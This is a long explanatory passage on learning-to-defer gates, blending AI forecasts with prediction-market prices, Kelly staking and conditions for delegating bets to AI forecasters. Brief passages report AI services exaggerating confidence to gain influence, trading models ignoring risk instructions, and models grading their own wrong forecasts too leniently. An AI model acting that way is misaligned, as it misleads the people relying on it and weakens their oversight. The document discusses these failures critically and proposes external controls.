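The gates described so far apply a threshold to a signal someone chose, such as trading volume. Learning to defer instead trains the gate on past cases, so it learns from their results when to use the model's answer and when to use someone else's. Most of the research concerns systems that share work with people, such as software that reads X-rays and passes some to a doctor.

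Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* because Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejection. Their example is a program that detects skin cancer but is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, it is better to use the program's answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues prove that the older approach is a special case of theirs, in which the expert's loss is the same on every case. That assumption does not fit reference forecasts, which are far more accurate on some kinds of question than on others.

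### The best rule and how to train it

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the loss on each case as follows:

- If the model answers, the loss is the model's error.
- If the model defers, the loss is the expert's error, plus any fee for consulting the expert.

When answers are simply right or wrong, the model should defer if the expert's chance of being wrong, plus the fee, is lower than the model's chance of being wrong. Suppose a mistake costs $1, and on a certain kind of X-ray the model is wrong 20% of the time and the doctor 10%. Using the model costs 20 cents on average. Deferring costs 10 cents plus the fee, so it is worthwhile if the fee is below 10 cents.

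Nobody knows these chances beforehand, so the gate has to learn them from past cases. It is hard to train a neural network to minimize the gate's total loss on those cases directly, because training makes many small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces the loss. The gate either defers or doesn't, so a small adjustment usually changes no decisions and leaves the loss the same, which gives the training process no direction to follow.

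Mozannar and Sontag therefore train the network on a smooth substitute for this loss. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The network divides 100% between all the options, and its loss on each past case is:

−log(share of the correct answer) − log(share of "defer")

The second term counts only if the expert was right. Training therefore raises the share of the correct answer on every case, and the share of "defer" on cases the expert got right. The trained network chooses the option with the largest share.

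For example, suppose that on questions of a certain kind the answer is "yes" 60% of the time. The shares that minimise the substitute loss depend on how often the expert is right:

| Option | Expert right 70% of the time | Expert right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 35% | 40% |
| No | 24% | 27% |
| Defer | 41% | 33% |
| **Decision** | Defer | Answer "yes" |

Both decisions match the best rule. Mozannar and Sontag prove that whenever training reaches the lowest possible substitute loss, the resulting decisions also have the lowest possible true loss, a property called consistency.

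This guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any rule. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) explain that minimising Mozannar and Sontag's substitute might not find a network that handles every case without loss, even if one of the chosen type exists. Later substitutes have the original guarantee and also ensure that minimising them finds such a network if it exists.

Training the model and the gate together also lets the model specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases, with an expert who handles the larger group perfectly and a simple model that can learn the smaller group but not both groups. Joint training lets the model learn the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert, instead of compromising between them and doing badly on each, as it does when trained alone. If the model is trained separately, comparing its confidence with the expert's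 afterwards cannot recover this benefit.

### When the model is already trained

Customers of an AI company usually can't retrain its language model to specialise. The two-stage version of learning to defer doesn't require this, because it trains only the gate and keeps the model fixed.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy lost by keeping the model fixed. Suppose that on some case the fixed model has a 60% chance of being right, a retrained model would have an 80% chance, and the expert has a 75% chance. With the fixed model, the best choice is to defer to the expert, so retraining would raise the chance of a right answer from 75% to 80%. But if the expert had an 85% chance, retraining would gain nothing, because the gate should defer either way. The paper does not conclude that two-stage training is necessarily worse.

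*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how bad a gate's decisions can be when all the forecasters are fixed. If the substitute loss is within *u* of its minimum and the true loss on any case is at most 1, the average true loss is within 2√*u* of its minimum. To guarantee an average true loss within 0.001 of its minimum, training must bring the substitute loss within 0.00000025 of its minimum. A gate may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem guarantees little about gains as small as those in forecasting.

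The same paper covers gates that also choose what information to buy before getting an answer. Information is worth buying when the expected reduction in error is larger than the price. This approach suits the gate that Lee and colleagues suggest, which could search the web before forecasting.

### Deferral for numerical predictions

Treating "defer" as an extra answer works only if there is a fixed list of answers, but a forecast can be any number between 0% and 100%. *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) therefore uses one function to make the prediction and another to choose the forecaster.

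With a single reference forecast, their method turns each resolved question into two training examples for the gate. One is labelled "use the model" and weighted by the reference's squared error plus any fee. The other is labelled "use the reference" and weighted by the model's squared error. A larger error by one forecaster therefore gives more weight to using the other.

For the rate cut, the market's forecast is 70% and the model's is 55%. If the cut happens, "use the model" gets a weight of 0.09 and "use the reference" gets 0.2025. If it does not, the weights are 0.49 and 0.3025, respectively. When the true chance is 55%, the average weight is 0.27 for "use the model" and 0.2475 for "use the reference", so the gate should use the model.

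Because the weights depend on the size of the errors, the gate learns which forecaster has the lower expected error, not which one is closer more often. In the earlier example, the reference was 10%, and the model's forecast and the true chance were both 30%. The average weights would be 0.25 from the reference's errors and 0.21 from the model's, so the gate would use the model even though the reference is closer to the outcome 70% of the time.

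Each question gives only weak evidence about which forecast is better. In the rate-cut example, the model's probability is exactly right and the market's is off by 15 percentage points, but "use the model" gets only 52% of the total weight because most of each forecast's error comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. A gate needs many similar questions to tell 52% from 50%.

### Learning while deferring

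The methods above learn from a fixed set of past cases. Several papers from 2026 study online deferral, in which the gate keeps learning as it makes decisions. The gate can get stuck on poor choices if it gets feedback only on the options it chooses.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model whose answers a gate can either accept or send to an expert. The gate learns whether an answer was right only if the expert checks it. Suppose the expert checks the model's first three answers at some confidence level, and all three are right by luck. A gate that estimates the model's accuracy from these three answers alone will accept every later answer at that level, so it will get no more feedback to correct its estimate.

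Their solution is to assume the lowest plausible accuracy. Over a run of 50,000 questions, three correct answers out of three would count as an accuracy of only about 1%, and 100 out of 100 as about 88%. The gate therefore defers often at first, when information is most useful. It also accounts for the expert's queue, because each check delays the next.

Forecasting largely avoids this problem. Most outcomes become public whichever forecast someone used, so a record of both forecasts on every question shows how each would have done. The problem returns if the operator saves money by running the AI only on questions that the gate selects. The operator would then learn nothing about how well the AI does on the other questions, unless it also ran the AI on a random sample of them.

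**Changing forecasters** make the problem harder. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, allow the available experts and their reliability to change. Their gate occasionally makes a random choice to collect information. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the gate's average disadvantage against the best fixed rule shrinks towards zero. The guaranteed improvement is slow in the general case, where halving the upper bound on that disadvantage takes about eight times as many decisions.

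A gate can learn faster if experts resemble each other. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that first learns how experts' forecasts move together from an archive of all their past forecasts. Seeing one expert's forecast then also gives information about the others. If two experts' forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, seeing one removes 64% of the uncertainty (variance) about the other. Experts can leave and return, and a new one can join without refitting the rest, although it needs initial assumptions supplied by hand. On three real datasets, the method had a lower average cost than eight alternatives.

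**Correcting the expert's answer** makes some inaccurate experts worth consulting. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts too high a temperature. The model might never be worth consulting if the gate must use its answer unchanged, but might be worth consulting every day if the gate can subtract the usual error.

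The correction takes time to learn, and a poor early correction can make a good expert look useless. If the gate then stops querying that expert, the correction never improves. The method therefore treats an expert as useful while its value is still uncertain, and starts each new expert with a correction learned from all the others. On four test datasets, it had a lower loss than seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged.

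### Blending instead of choosing

In most of this research, the model's answer is free and the expert charges a fee. In forecasting it is usually the other way round, since anyone can look up the market price for free but an AI forecast may cost several dollars.

Someone who already has both forecasts can blend them instead of choosing one. Madras and colleagues write the system's forecast as (1 − *s*) times the model's plus *s* times the expert's, where *s* is 0 or 1, which is a blend that gives all the weight to one forecast. Allowing weights in between cannot worsen the best possible score and may improve it.

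The correction in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* adjusts the purchased answer according to how far it is from the free one, and blending is a special case of this. If the market's 70% is the free forecast and the AI's 55% is the purchased one, moving the AI's forecast four-fifths of the way to the market's gives 67%. This is a blend with a weight of 0.2 on the AI.

In the earlier numerical example, where the two forecasts typically differed by 20 percentage points, giving the model a quarter of the weight on every question lowered the Brier score from 0.08 to 0.0775. Using the model alone on a random quarter of the questions would raise it to 0.085. A gate that has to choose one forecast would use the reference and miss the 0.0025 improvement from blending. Choosing is as good as blending only when the best weight for the model is 0 or 1.

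A gate can improve on a single blend only if different kinds of question need different weights. Tiwari and colleagues derive how much it gains. For each kind of question, the gain is the squared difference between its best weight and the best single weight, multiplied by the mean squared disagreement between the forecasts. The overall gain is the average over all questions. For example, suppose the best weight is 0 on half the questions and 0.5 on the rest, and the forecasts again typically differ by 20 points. The best single weight is then 0.25, and using separate weights improves the score by a further 0.0025.

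Blending with a weight picked in advance can easily make forecasts worse. Tao and colleagues combined the average of four models with the market price on Polymarket and Kalshi. Over all forecasts, the market scored 0.199 and the models' average scored 0.224 (lower is better). A blend that gave the models half the weight scored 0.205, and one that gave them a fifth scored 0.200, slightly worse than the market alone. By the blending formula, these scores imply that the best weight for the models was close to zero. For Alur and colleagues' system on heavily traded markets, it was about a third. The right weight depends on the models and the markets, so someone has to estimate it from results.

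### A gate fitted to past results

Tiwari and colleagues built a gate that does this. It combines the reference with forecasts from four language models that have not seen the reference. For each new question, the gate works as follows:

1. Take only past questions whose outcomes were known before the date of the new forecast.
2. Using all of them, find the weights on the reference and the four models that give the lowest squared error. The weights must add up to one but can be negative. A small penalty discourages extreme weights.
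3. Repeat the calculation using only past questions from the same source, such as Manifold.
4. Average the two sets of weights. With *n* past questions from the source, its own weights count for *n*/(*n* + 50) and the overall weights count for the rest.
5. Blend the five forecasts, and cut off any result below 0% or above 100%.
6. Recalibrate the blend by comparing earlier blended forecasts with their outcomes. If events given 80% happened 85% of the time, for example, raise 80% to 85%.

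The gate returns the reference unchanged until 150 questions have resolved in total. After that, it uses the overall weights for any source with no resolved questions.

The fourth step, shrinkage, pulls each source's weights toward the overall weights so that they don't fit a few lucky results. Suppose the total weight on the models is 0.10 overall but 0.40 for a source with 25 resolved questions. The source's own weights count for 25/(25 + 50), or one third, so the models get 0.20. If all four models forecast 55% and the reference is 70%, the blend is 67% before recalibration. With 200 resolved questions, the source's own weights would count for 80%.

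The sixth step must not use later information either. Tiwari and colleagues recalibrate with the forecasts the gate would have made at the time, and never recompute them with newer weights.

They tested the gate in date order on 4,974 questions. The reference in the table is also recalibrated.

| Forecast | Brier score | Improvement on the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Best single language model | 0.0946 | −24.94% |
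| Best blend of the four models alone | 0.0873 | −15.30% |
| Reference | 0.0757 | 0 |
| Blend with the same weights for every source | 0.0743 | 1.91% |
| The gate | 0.0732 | 3.35% |
| Best of four more flexible methods | 0.0730 | 3.57% |

The 95% confidence interval for the gate's improvement runs from 1.80% to 4.90%. A small part of the improvement may come from the recalibration method. When the researchers recalibrated the reference by the same method as the gate, the reference's score improved to 0.0756, which would reduce the gate's improvement to about 3.1%.

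Blending alone produced more than half of the total gain of 0.0025. Using separate weights for each source added 0.0011 (confidence interval 0.0003 to 0.0019).

At any one time, the gate gives every question from the same source the same weights, so it does not pick out individual questions on which the models are better. The four flexible methods used information about each question, including how much the models disagreed, how close the reference was to 50% and how long remained until the outcome, but none was detectably better than the gate. It seems that either these signals add little for these models once the source is known, or 5,000 questions are too few to learn how to use them. The flexible methods also left out trading volume and crowd size, which the same researchers found were linked to how much weight the models deserved.

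The later test was inconclusive. It found a gain of 0.0023, but the confidence interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049, which includes zero. Its 1,173 questions covered only 947 separate events or data series, and Tiwari and colleagues calculate that reliable confirmation would need about 1,797. With 947, the test had only about an even chance of detecting the original gain, so its inconclusive result is weak evidence against the gate.

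Both tests used forecasts that the models made after the events. The researchers required each model's training data to end at least 31 days before the date of the forecast, which reduces but does not remove the risk of leaked answers.

### Whether to show the model the price

Tiwari and colleagues had good reason to hide the reference from the models. As described earlier, showing it roughly halved what the models added to it and raised the correlation between their forecasts and the reference from 0.60 to 0.84. A gate can on its own move a forecast closer to the market, but it cannot restore a useful disagreement that the model has dropped.

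The earnings-call markets in *Forecasting Future Language* may be an exception. When the researchers told a model to revise the market price, a mixture of its forecast and that price had a lower Brier score than the market alone. Including the price only as background information helped less. This does not prove that showing the price was better than hiding it, since blending the price with forecasts made without seeing it might have lowered the score further.

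The safest procedure is to record the model's forecast before it sees the market price, then ask it for a revised one. The gate can learn from past results how much weight to give each forecast. The second forecast takes little extra work if the model has already done its research.

### Track records expire

A gate needs a record of the model's past forecasts, and the model may be obsolete before the record is long enough. If an operator asks a new model 100 independent questions a month, and each takes three months to resolve, the first 150 results for Tiwari and colleagues' gate would take four and a half months to collect. The 1,797 needed to confirm a gain of 0.0025 would take 21 months.

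Models change much faster than that. Lee and colleagues' study from April 2026 tested GPT-5.2, and by October Wang and colleagues were testing GPT-6 Astra. In Tiwari and colleagues' study, the models' training data ended in December 2023 and June 2024, so even the longest record of this kind describes models that few people would now choose for forecasting. A new search tool or changed instructions can also make an old record less relevant.

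The quickest way to build a record for a new model is to test it on old questions, as Tiwari and colleagues did. But the answers may have leaked into the model's training data, so only the few questions from after its training cutoff are usable. Using questions that resolve within days is also faster, though a model's advantage on those may not carry over to questions that take a year.

**Starting with the previous model's weights** is more promising for a blend than for a gate that chooses one forecast. Under the blending formula, a weight improves on the reference as long as the new model's best weight is more than half that weight. A weight of 0.25 carried over from an old model would therefore help if the new model's best weight were above 0.125. Replacing the reference entirely is the same as using a weight of 1, so it helps only if the best weight is above 0.5. As results came in, the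 operator could gradually shift to weights based on the new model's record, using the same kind of shrinkage that the gate uses for sources.

This would be safe if newer models always added at least as much to market prices as older ones. Vaticinus Research found that the standard models released in 2026 added no more than those from 2024, even though the field's overall accuracy had improved, which gives some reason to doubt it. A new model that reads the same news as traders, or finds the market price itself, could score better alone than its predecessor but deserve less weight.

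Evidence about the reference's weaknesses should stay useful longer than evidence about the AI. If a market has few traders and reacts slowly to news, that doesn't change when an AI company releases a new model. An operator could therefore keep the old pattern of weights on the AI's forecasts, higher in thin markets and close to zero in busy ones, and use new results mainly to adjust their overall level. That takes far fewer questions than estimating every weight again. The pattern would still need checking, because traders may use the new models to correct the market's errors themselves.

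The operator can also keep running the old model beside the new one, so that the old model's record continues to grow while the new one starts its own. This is easiest with models that anyone can download, like the four in Tiwari and colleagues' test, because no company can withdraw them. But without search, the old model's knowledge becomes more outdated each month, so the weight its record justified a year ago may now be too high, even if the model hasn't changed.

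## Delegating bets and decisions to an AI forecaster

Betting is a useful test of delegation because it produces a measurable profit or loss, and a trader can abstain from any bet. It is also a hard test, because a model that only matches the market price has no reason to bet, and one that does bet has to gain enough to cover trading costs.

### Accurate forecasts that lose money

Prophet Arena, the live benchmark behind *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, turns every forecast into a $1 bet, with no option to abstain. The bet goes on the side that is cheaper relative to the model's probability. If the market probability of a rate cut is 70%, a "yes" contract costs 70 cents and a "no" contract costs 30 cents. A model that forecasts 55% gives "no" a 45% chance, so the dollar buys 3.33 "no" contracts, which pay $3.33 if there is no cut and nothing otherwise. The average payout is $1.50 if the model's forecast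 is right and $1 if the market's is.

All 23 model set-ups lost money under this rule, and their accuracy was a poor guide to how much.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average payout per $1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.899 |
| o3 | 0.188 | $0.959 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | $0.982 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | $0.884 |

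GPT-5 was about as accurate as the market and lost almost 6 cents per dollar. A forecaster who repeated the market's probabilities would have lost 10 cents, so much of the loss probably came from trading costs and having to bet on every question.

A more accurate forecast can also earn less money, because a bettor with a fixed stake chooses a side based only on whether the forecast is above or below the price. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* gives an example in which the price is 50% and the true chance is 60%. A forecast of 45% has a better expected Brier score than one of 90% (0.2625 against 0.33). But a bettor using the 45% forecast would bet on "no" and get back 80 cents per dollar on average, while one using the 90% forecast would bet on "yes" and get back $1.20.

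Small errors on unlikely events are also expensive. Suppose a contract costs 5 cents, the model forecasts 6% and the true chance is 4%. The model's expected Brier score is only 0.0003 worse than the market's. But someone who bets a dollar on the model's forecast gets 20 contracts, which pay back 80 cents on average, a loss of 20%.

### Letting models abstain

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) tested seven models that could bet on or skip each market. The models received news and current offers for about 5,100 Polymarket markets in February 2026, and the researchers simulated each trade against those offers. Two models earned returns of 17.6% and 6.2%, while the other five lost between 9% and 25%.

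Even the two gains may have been luck. The average return per trade was only about 0.02 standard deviations for one and 0.01 for the other. Over 5,000 independent trades, that puts the gains roughly 1.4 and 0.7 standard errors above zero.

The option to skip helped little because the models stated high confidence in almost everything they chose. Average stated confidence was between 81% and 87% for every model, while the share of correct predictions ranged from 43% to 75%. Staking more on the more confident predictions improved all seven returns by 1 to 7 percentage points but made no losing model profitable. Returns shrank as the stake per trade rose from $10 to $1,000, because a large order uses up the cheapest offers and the rest is filled at higher prices.

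Tests with real money had similar results. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, and they lost between 16% and 31%. On Polymarket, where they could search for markets themselves, the models lost only 1.1% on average over the last four weeks. They may have found better markets there, but they also traded much less, making 481 trades compared with 2,916 over the whole period on Kalshi. One model made no trades on Polymarket.

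Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four models forecast all 104 matches and stake up to $100 of virtual money on each. None of the models had a better Brier score than the bookmakers' odds. The models' returns ranged from −18% to +10%, but betting $100 on the favourite in every match would also have returned 10%.

Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the odds in every forecast, yet 58% of its bets were against the favourite. It was the only model to lose money overall. Bets against the favourite also lost money for two of the other three models. Grok made a profit on them, but it placed only five. Favourites won more often than their odds implied in this tournament, so the same bets might have done better in another year.

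Agents that trade other assets have not shown an advantage either. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested them on shares and found that no run earned a significant return beyond what came from exposure to the market. A simple trend-following rule made more than every agent. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two large groups of agents that users had set up, including 3,505 that traded cryptocurrency with their users' money. Neither group could predict which way prices would move.

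Losing money does not make these systems unusually bad traders. More than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the U.S. midterms, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. But someone deciding whether to delegate bets to an AI forecaster could instead not bet and keep the money.

Some startup founders claim to do far better. One told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another that his company was beating the stock market by 25%. A trader with no advantage would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, however they placed their bets. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for any one trader's gain of that size, but it is more plausible if that trader is the most successful of a very large number of traders.

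The claim could also be true without contradicting the tests, which mostly used standard models with simple instructions. The first founder said he could not repeat the result, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and others were now competing for the rest. A customer who delegates money to such a system today would get only the advantage that remains.

### How much to stake

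A trader can have a real advantage and still lose most of their money by betting too much. The Kelly criterion, published in 1956, gives the share of capital to stake for the fastest long-run growth. For a contract with price *q* and a chance *p* of paying out, the share is:

Stake = (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

Suppose the price is 50% and a model forecasts 60%. The formula gives a stake of 20% of capital. If the true chance is 53%, the contract is still underpriced, but the best stake is only 6%. The table shows what happens to $1,000 over 100 such bets if 53 of them win.

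| Share of capital staked each time | Capital after 100 bets |
|---|---|
| 5% | $1,191 |
| 6% | $1,197 |
| 10% | $1,105 |
| 12% | $998 |
| 20% | $438 |

A 20% gain followed by a 20% loss leaves 96% of the original capital, so each win paired with a loss costs 4%. The six extra wins cannot make up for 47 such pairs. With a 6% stake, each pair costs only 0.36%, and the six extra wins are enough to make up for the 47 pairs.

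The average result of staking 20% is about $3,300 because a few very lucky runs make enormous profits, but most people who bet this way would lose money.

The right stake is the recommended stake multiplied by the model's best weight in a blend with the market price. The model's forecast was 10 points from the price and the true probability was 3 points from it in the same direction, so the best weight was 0.3 and the right stake was 0.3 times the recommended 20%, or 6%. A trader who knows the best weight from past results can correct any recommended stake this way.

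Staking the full amount that the formula recommends for a forecast *f* multiplies capital by *f*/*q* if the event happens and by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *q*) if it does not. The logarithm of that multiple is exactly the market's log score minus the model's. Before costs, capital therefore grows in the long run only if the model has a better log score than the market price, that is, only if it has a replacement advantage. Someone who bets on a well-chosen blend of the model's forecast and the market price can profit from combination value alone.

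A trader should still abstain unless the expected gain is larger than the trading costs. If the blend puts the chance of the rate cut at 66.25%, a "no" contract priced at 30 cents is worth 33.75 cents. Zhang and colleagues note that buying and selling prices are often 2 to 5 cents apart. With a 4-cent gap centered on 30 cents, the buyer pays 32 cents, which leaves an expected gain of 1.75 cents before fees.

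*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the betting rule matters by applying several rules to the same forecasts on Polymarket.

| Betting rule | Bets | Return |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast above the price | 58 | −10.7% |
| The same bets, with stakes in proportion to the gap | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10, only if the gap is more than 5 points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10, after checks for old data, low confidence, thin trading and related bets | 42 | −4.7% |
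| The same checks, with a quarter of the Kelly stake | 42 | +15.9% |

Without the checks, staking more where the model disagreed most lost heavily, as expected if wide gaps often come from gross mistakes. The profit in the last row is weaker evidence. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than always forecasting 50%. The last two rules used the same 42 bets, so the profit depended entirely on which bets happened to get the larger stakes. The researchers also designed the winning system.

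A quarter of the Kelly stake is still a sensible precaution. In the earlier example it is 5%, which does almost as well as the best stake. The full Kelly stake is especially dangerous with a forecaster that only gives 0% or 100%. If such a forecaster is right 99 times out of 100, it has an excellent Brier score of 0.01, but a bettor using the full Kelly stake would bet everything on each forecast and lose it all at the first mistake.

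Limits on stakes should be set in the trading software, where the model cannot override them. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that the models in *Prediction Arena* often did not follow the advice about risk in their instructions, and that only fixed limits worked, such as a cap of 15% of the account on any one market.

### When a better probability changes a decision

Most people who want a forecast have a decision to make, and a better probability helps them only if it changes that decision. Suppose a factory can pay $20,000 for extra stock in case a strike stops its deliveries. Without the stock, a strike would cost it $100,000. Buying the stock is worthwhile if the chance of a strike is above 20%, which is the cost of the stock divided by the loss it prevents.

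| Reference | AI | Effect of following the AI | Value if the AI is exactly right | Value if the reference is exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | None, the factory buys either way | $0 | $0 |
| 25% | 10% | The factory no longer buys | +$10,000 | −$5,000 |
| 15% | 25% | The factory buys | +$5,000 | −$5,000 |

If the AI is right, its forecast improves the Brier score most in the first row, but that improvement is worth nothing to the factory. The AI's forecast is worth the most in the second row, because it is far below the threshold while the other forecast is above it.

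The factory can blend the two forecasts. In the second row, the blend falls below 20% once the AI's weight is more than one third. An AI with a best weight of 0.4 would be the worse forecaster on its own, but including its forecast would still justify not buying the stock.

When costs are unequal, very small differences between forecasts can matter. If the stock cost $1,000 instead, the threshold would be 1%. If the factory then relied on an incorrect forecast of 0.5% when the correct one was 2%, it would go without the stock, saving $1,000 but taking on an expected loss of $2,000. The error would worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.0002, too little for any realistic test to detect in the average score.

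A gate for decisions should therefore measure the money gained or lost, and give the most weight to questions where the forecasts are close to the threshold. Calibration is essential for these questions because a probability must be right to be weighed against costs, as Wang and colleagues point out in their study of forecasting agents.

### Conditions for delegating

These results suggest five conditions for letting an AI forecast affect bets or decisions:

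1. **The reference is the default.** The AI's forecast gets no weight until past results justify it.
2. **Someone else controls the gate.** Neither the model nor the company that sells it decides how much its forecast counts.
3. **Every forecast goes into a log.** The log includes the time, the reference at that moment, the decision and the outcome. It also covers a random sample of questions on which the gate would ignore the AI.
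4. **Permission expires.** A new model, search tool or set of instructions triggers a review and lower limits until new results arrive.
5. **Fixed limits cap the possible loss.** They apply however confident the model is.

The second condition is partly a response to the weak self-assessment described earlier. Models are also unreliable at grading their own past forecasts. In the World Cup study, Ding and colleagues gave each model the final score and asked whether its forecast had been correct. ChatGPT labeled only 36% of its wrong picks incorrect and most of the others partially correct, while Gemini labeled 86% of its wrong picks incorrect. If the gate had used the models' own grading, ChatGPT's record would have looked better than it was.

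Commercial incentives add to the problem, because a company that charges for each forecast earns nothing when a customer decides the market price is good enough. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* warns that AI services may exaggerate their confidence to gain influence or rewards.

The mechanism in that paper makes exaggeration expensive. Each service stakes an amount on its forecast and receives:

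Payment = stake × (advantage over the other services − *c* × stake)

Here *c* is a constant that penalizes large stakes. The best stake is the expected advantage divided by 2*c*, so a service that expects twice the advantage should stake twice as much, and one that expects no advantage should stake nothing. The stakes are then used as the weights in a blend. In the older mechanism that the paper improves on, the best stake is either zero or the maximum, which gives much less information.

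This removes the reward for exaggerating but does not enable a service to recognise its own advantage. In the experiments, a separate network used past payments to learn how much to stake, so it too depended on a record of outcomes. The company also has to bear the penalty, because a language model has no money of its own to lose.

### People who trust the forecast too much

A good gate achieves little if the decision-maker ignores it. In the earlier blending example, the best weight for the model was 0.25. Someone who found the model's explanation convincing and gave it a weight of 0.6 would get a Brier score of 0.0824, worse than the 0.08 from ignoring the model.

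People may find it hard to avoid this, because a model can sound as sure when it is wrong as when it is right. In *PolyBench*, the models' average stated confidence was above 80% in every subject, including cryptocurrency, where they lost heavily. Thousands of people have already given real money to trading agents with no demonstrated advantage.

The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten expects people to accept a precise figure such as 11% more readily from an AI than from a human expert. But he reacted the opposite way himself when two AI systems gave a US–China treaty to slow down AI a chance of 1% and 2.2%. He had hoped for such a treaty, and he decided the question was outside the range on which the systems were reliable. He may be right, but people can always find such a reason when they dislike a forecast. Both accounts are anecdotes, and controlled experiments would be much better evidence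 of how people use these forecasts.

A simple precaution is to show the decision-maker the blended probability before the AI's argument. For the rate cut, someone who first sees 66.25% next to the market's 70% will understand that the AI's record justifies a small adjustment, which they might miss if they first read a persuasive argument for 55%. People should also write down their own estimate before they see the AI's, so that they can use the log to check whether their changes help.

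### Prices set by other AIs

The forecast that an AI is compared with may become less independent of the AI. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, reported that customers of the investing app Public can now have AI agents trade on real-world events. As more traders do this, the market price will increasingly be an average of AI forecasts.

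Such an average could be less accurate than it looks if the traders' errors are correlated. If ten traders' estimates are each typically off by 10 percentage points, their average is typically off by about 3 points when the errors are independent, but by 8 when the errors have a correlation of 0.6.

AI forecasts tend to be similar. The four models in the World Cup study chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and their probabilities correlated with the odds at 0.97 to 0.99. Some similarity is reasonable, since the models were forecasting the same matches and could look up the same odds. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes part of the problem to training models to give answers that people prefer.

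Someone delegating to the AI could then no longer treat its agreement with the market price as an independent second opinion, because both could rest on the same mistaken article. The AI's forecast would also add less information beyond what the price already reflects.

Traders who bet against these shared mistakes will probably limit the damage, though less so in thin markets. An operator should keep checking the accuracy of both the AI and the market, crowd or experts it is compared with.

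### Questions without a reference

Many important decisions depend on questions that no market or panel has forecast. Some of these questions will not resolve for decades, so there is no record from which to build a gate. For the question about the common cold mentioned earlier, Astral Codex Ten also consulted a second AI system, which gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, who gave 5–10%. Both answers are close to the first system's 7%, but this is only partly reassuring because all three may share the same error.

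Success on short questions may not carry over to such cases. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year, and it has since solved one. One such miss is weak evidence of bias, but repeated underestimates suggest that the forecasters are biased.

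Conditional questions ask how likely something is if something else happens first, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. According to Alexander, AI systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters. Conditional forecasts are slow to test because a forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true.

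Policy questions are harder still, because even a perfect conditional forecast can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose half of all years are recessions, and governments adopt a jobs programme in 80% of recessions and 20% of good years.

| | Chance that unemployment rises with the programme | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| In a recession | 70% | 80% |
| In a good year | 10% | 20% |
| All years together | 58% | 32% |

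The programme lowers the chance of rising unemployment by 10 points in both kinds of year. But someone who asks only for the two conditional forecasts will get correct answers of 58% with the programme and 32% without it, and may conclude that the programme is harmful. The chance is higher with the programme because governments mostly adopt it when unemployment is already likely to rise.

One remedy is to ask about each set of circumstances separately. Ten yes/no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI. Alexander says at least one company already does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

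Causal forecasts are difficult to test because researchers can't observe what would have happened if a different decision had been made. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on many times. They can then compare the AI's forecast of the decision's effect with what happens in the game. The game is much simpler than the world, so the results may show how much harder causal questions are for AI systems, but not how far to trust a particular policy forecast.

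Acting on a forecast can also make the AI's track record misleading. If a factory's managers offer higher pay because the AI forecast a strike, and the strike does not happen, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful. The log must include such actions so that nobody gives the AI less weight because its warning helped prevent a strike.

### The case for delegating more now

Waiting for proof also has a drawback, because some questions would otherwise get only a guess. Alexander points out that a forecast from a team of human superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, while prediction markets cover only a small number of popular questions. The AI forecast about colds cost $8. The best systems now match expert panels on average, so they can offer something close to expert judgment on questions that neither superforecasters nor markets would cover.

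In these cases, the AI's forecast should be compared with that guess. Suppose the factory's managers face 100 choices like the one about the strike each year and have no outside forecast for any of them. AI forecasts for all 100 would cost $800. If the forecasts improved one decision by $10,000 and worsened another by $5,000, the factory would be $4,200 better off after paying for them.

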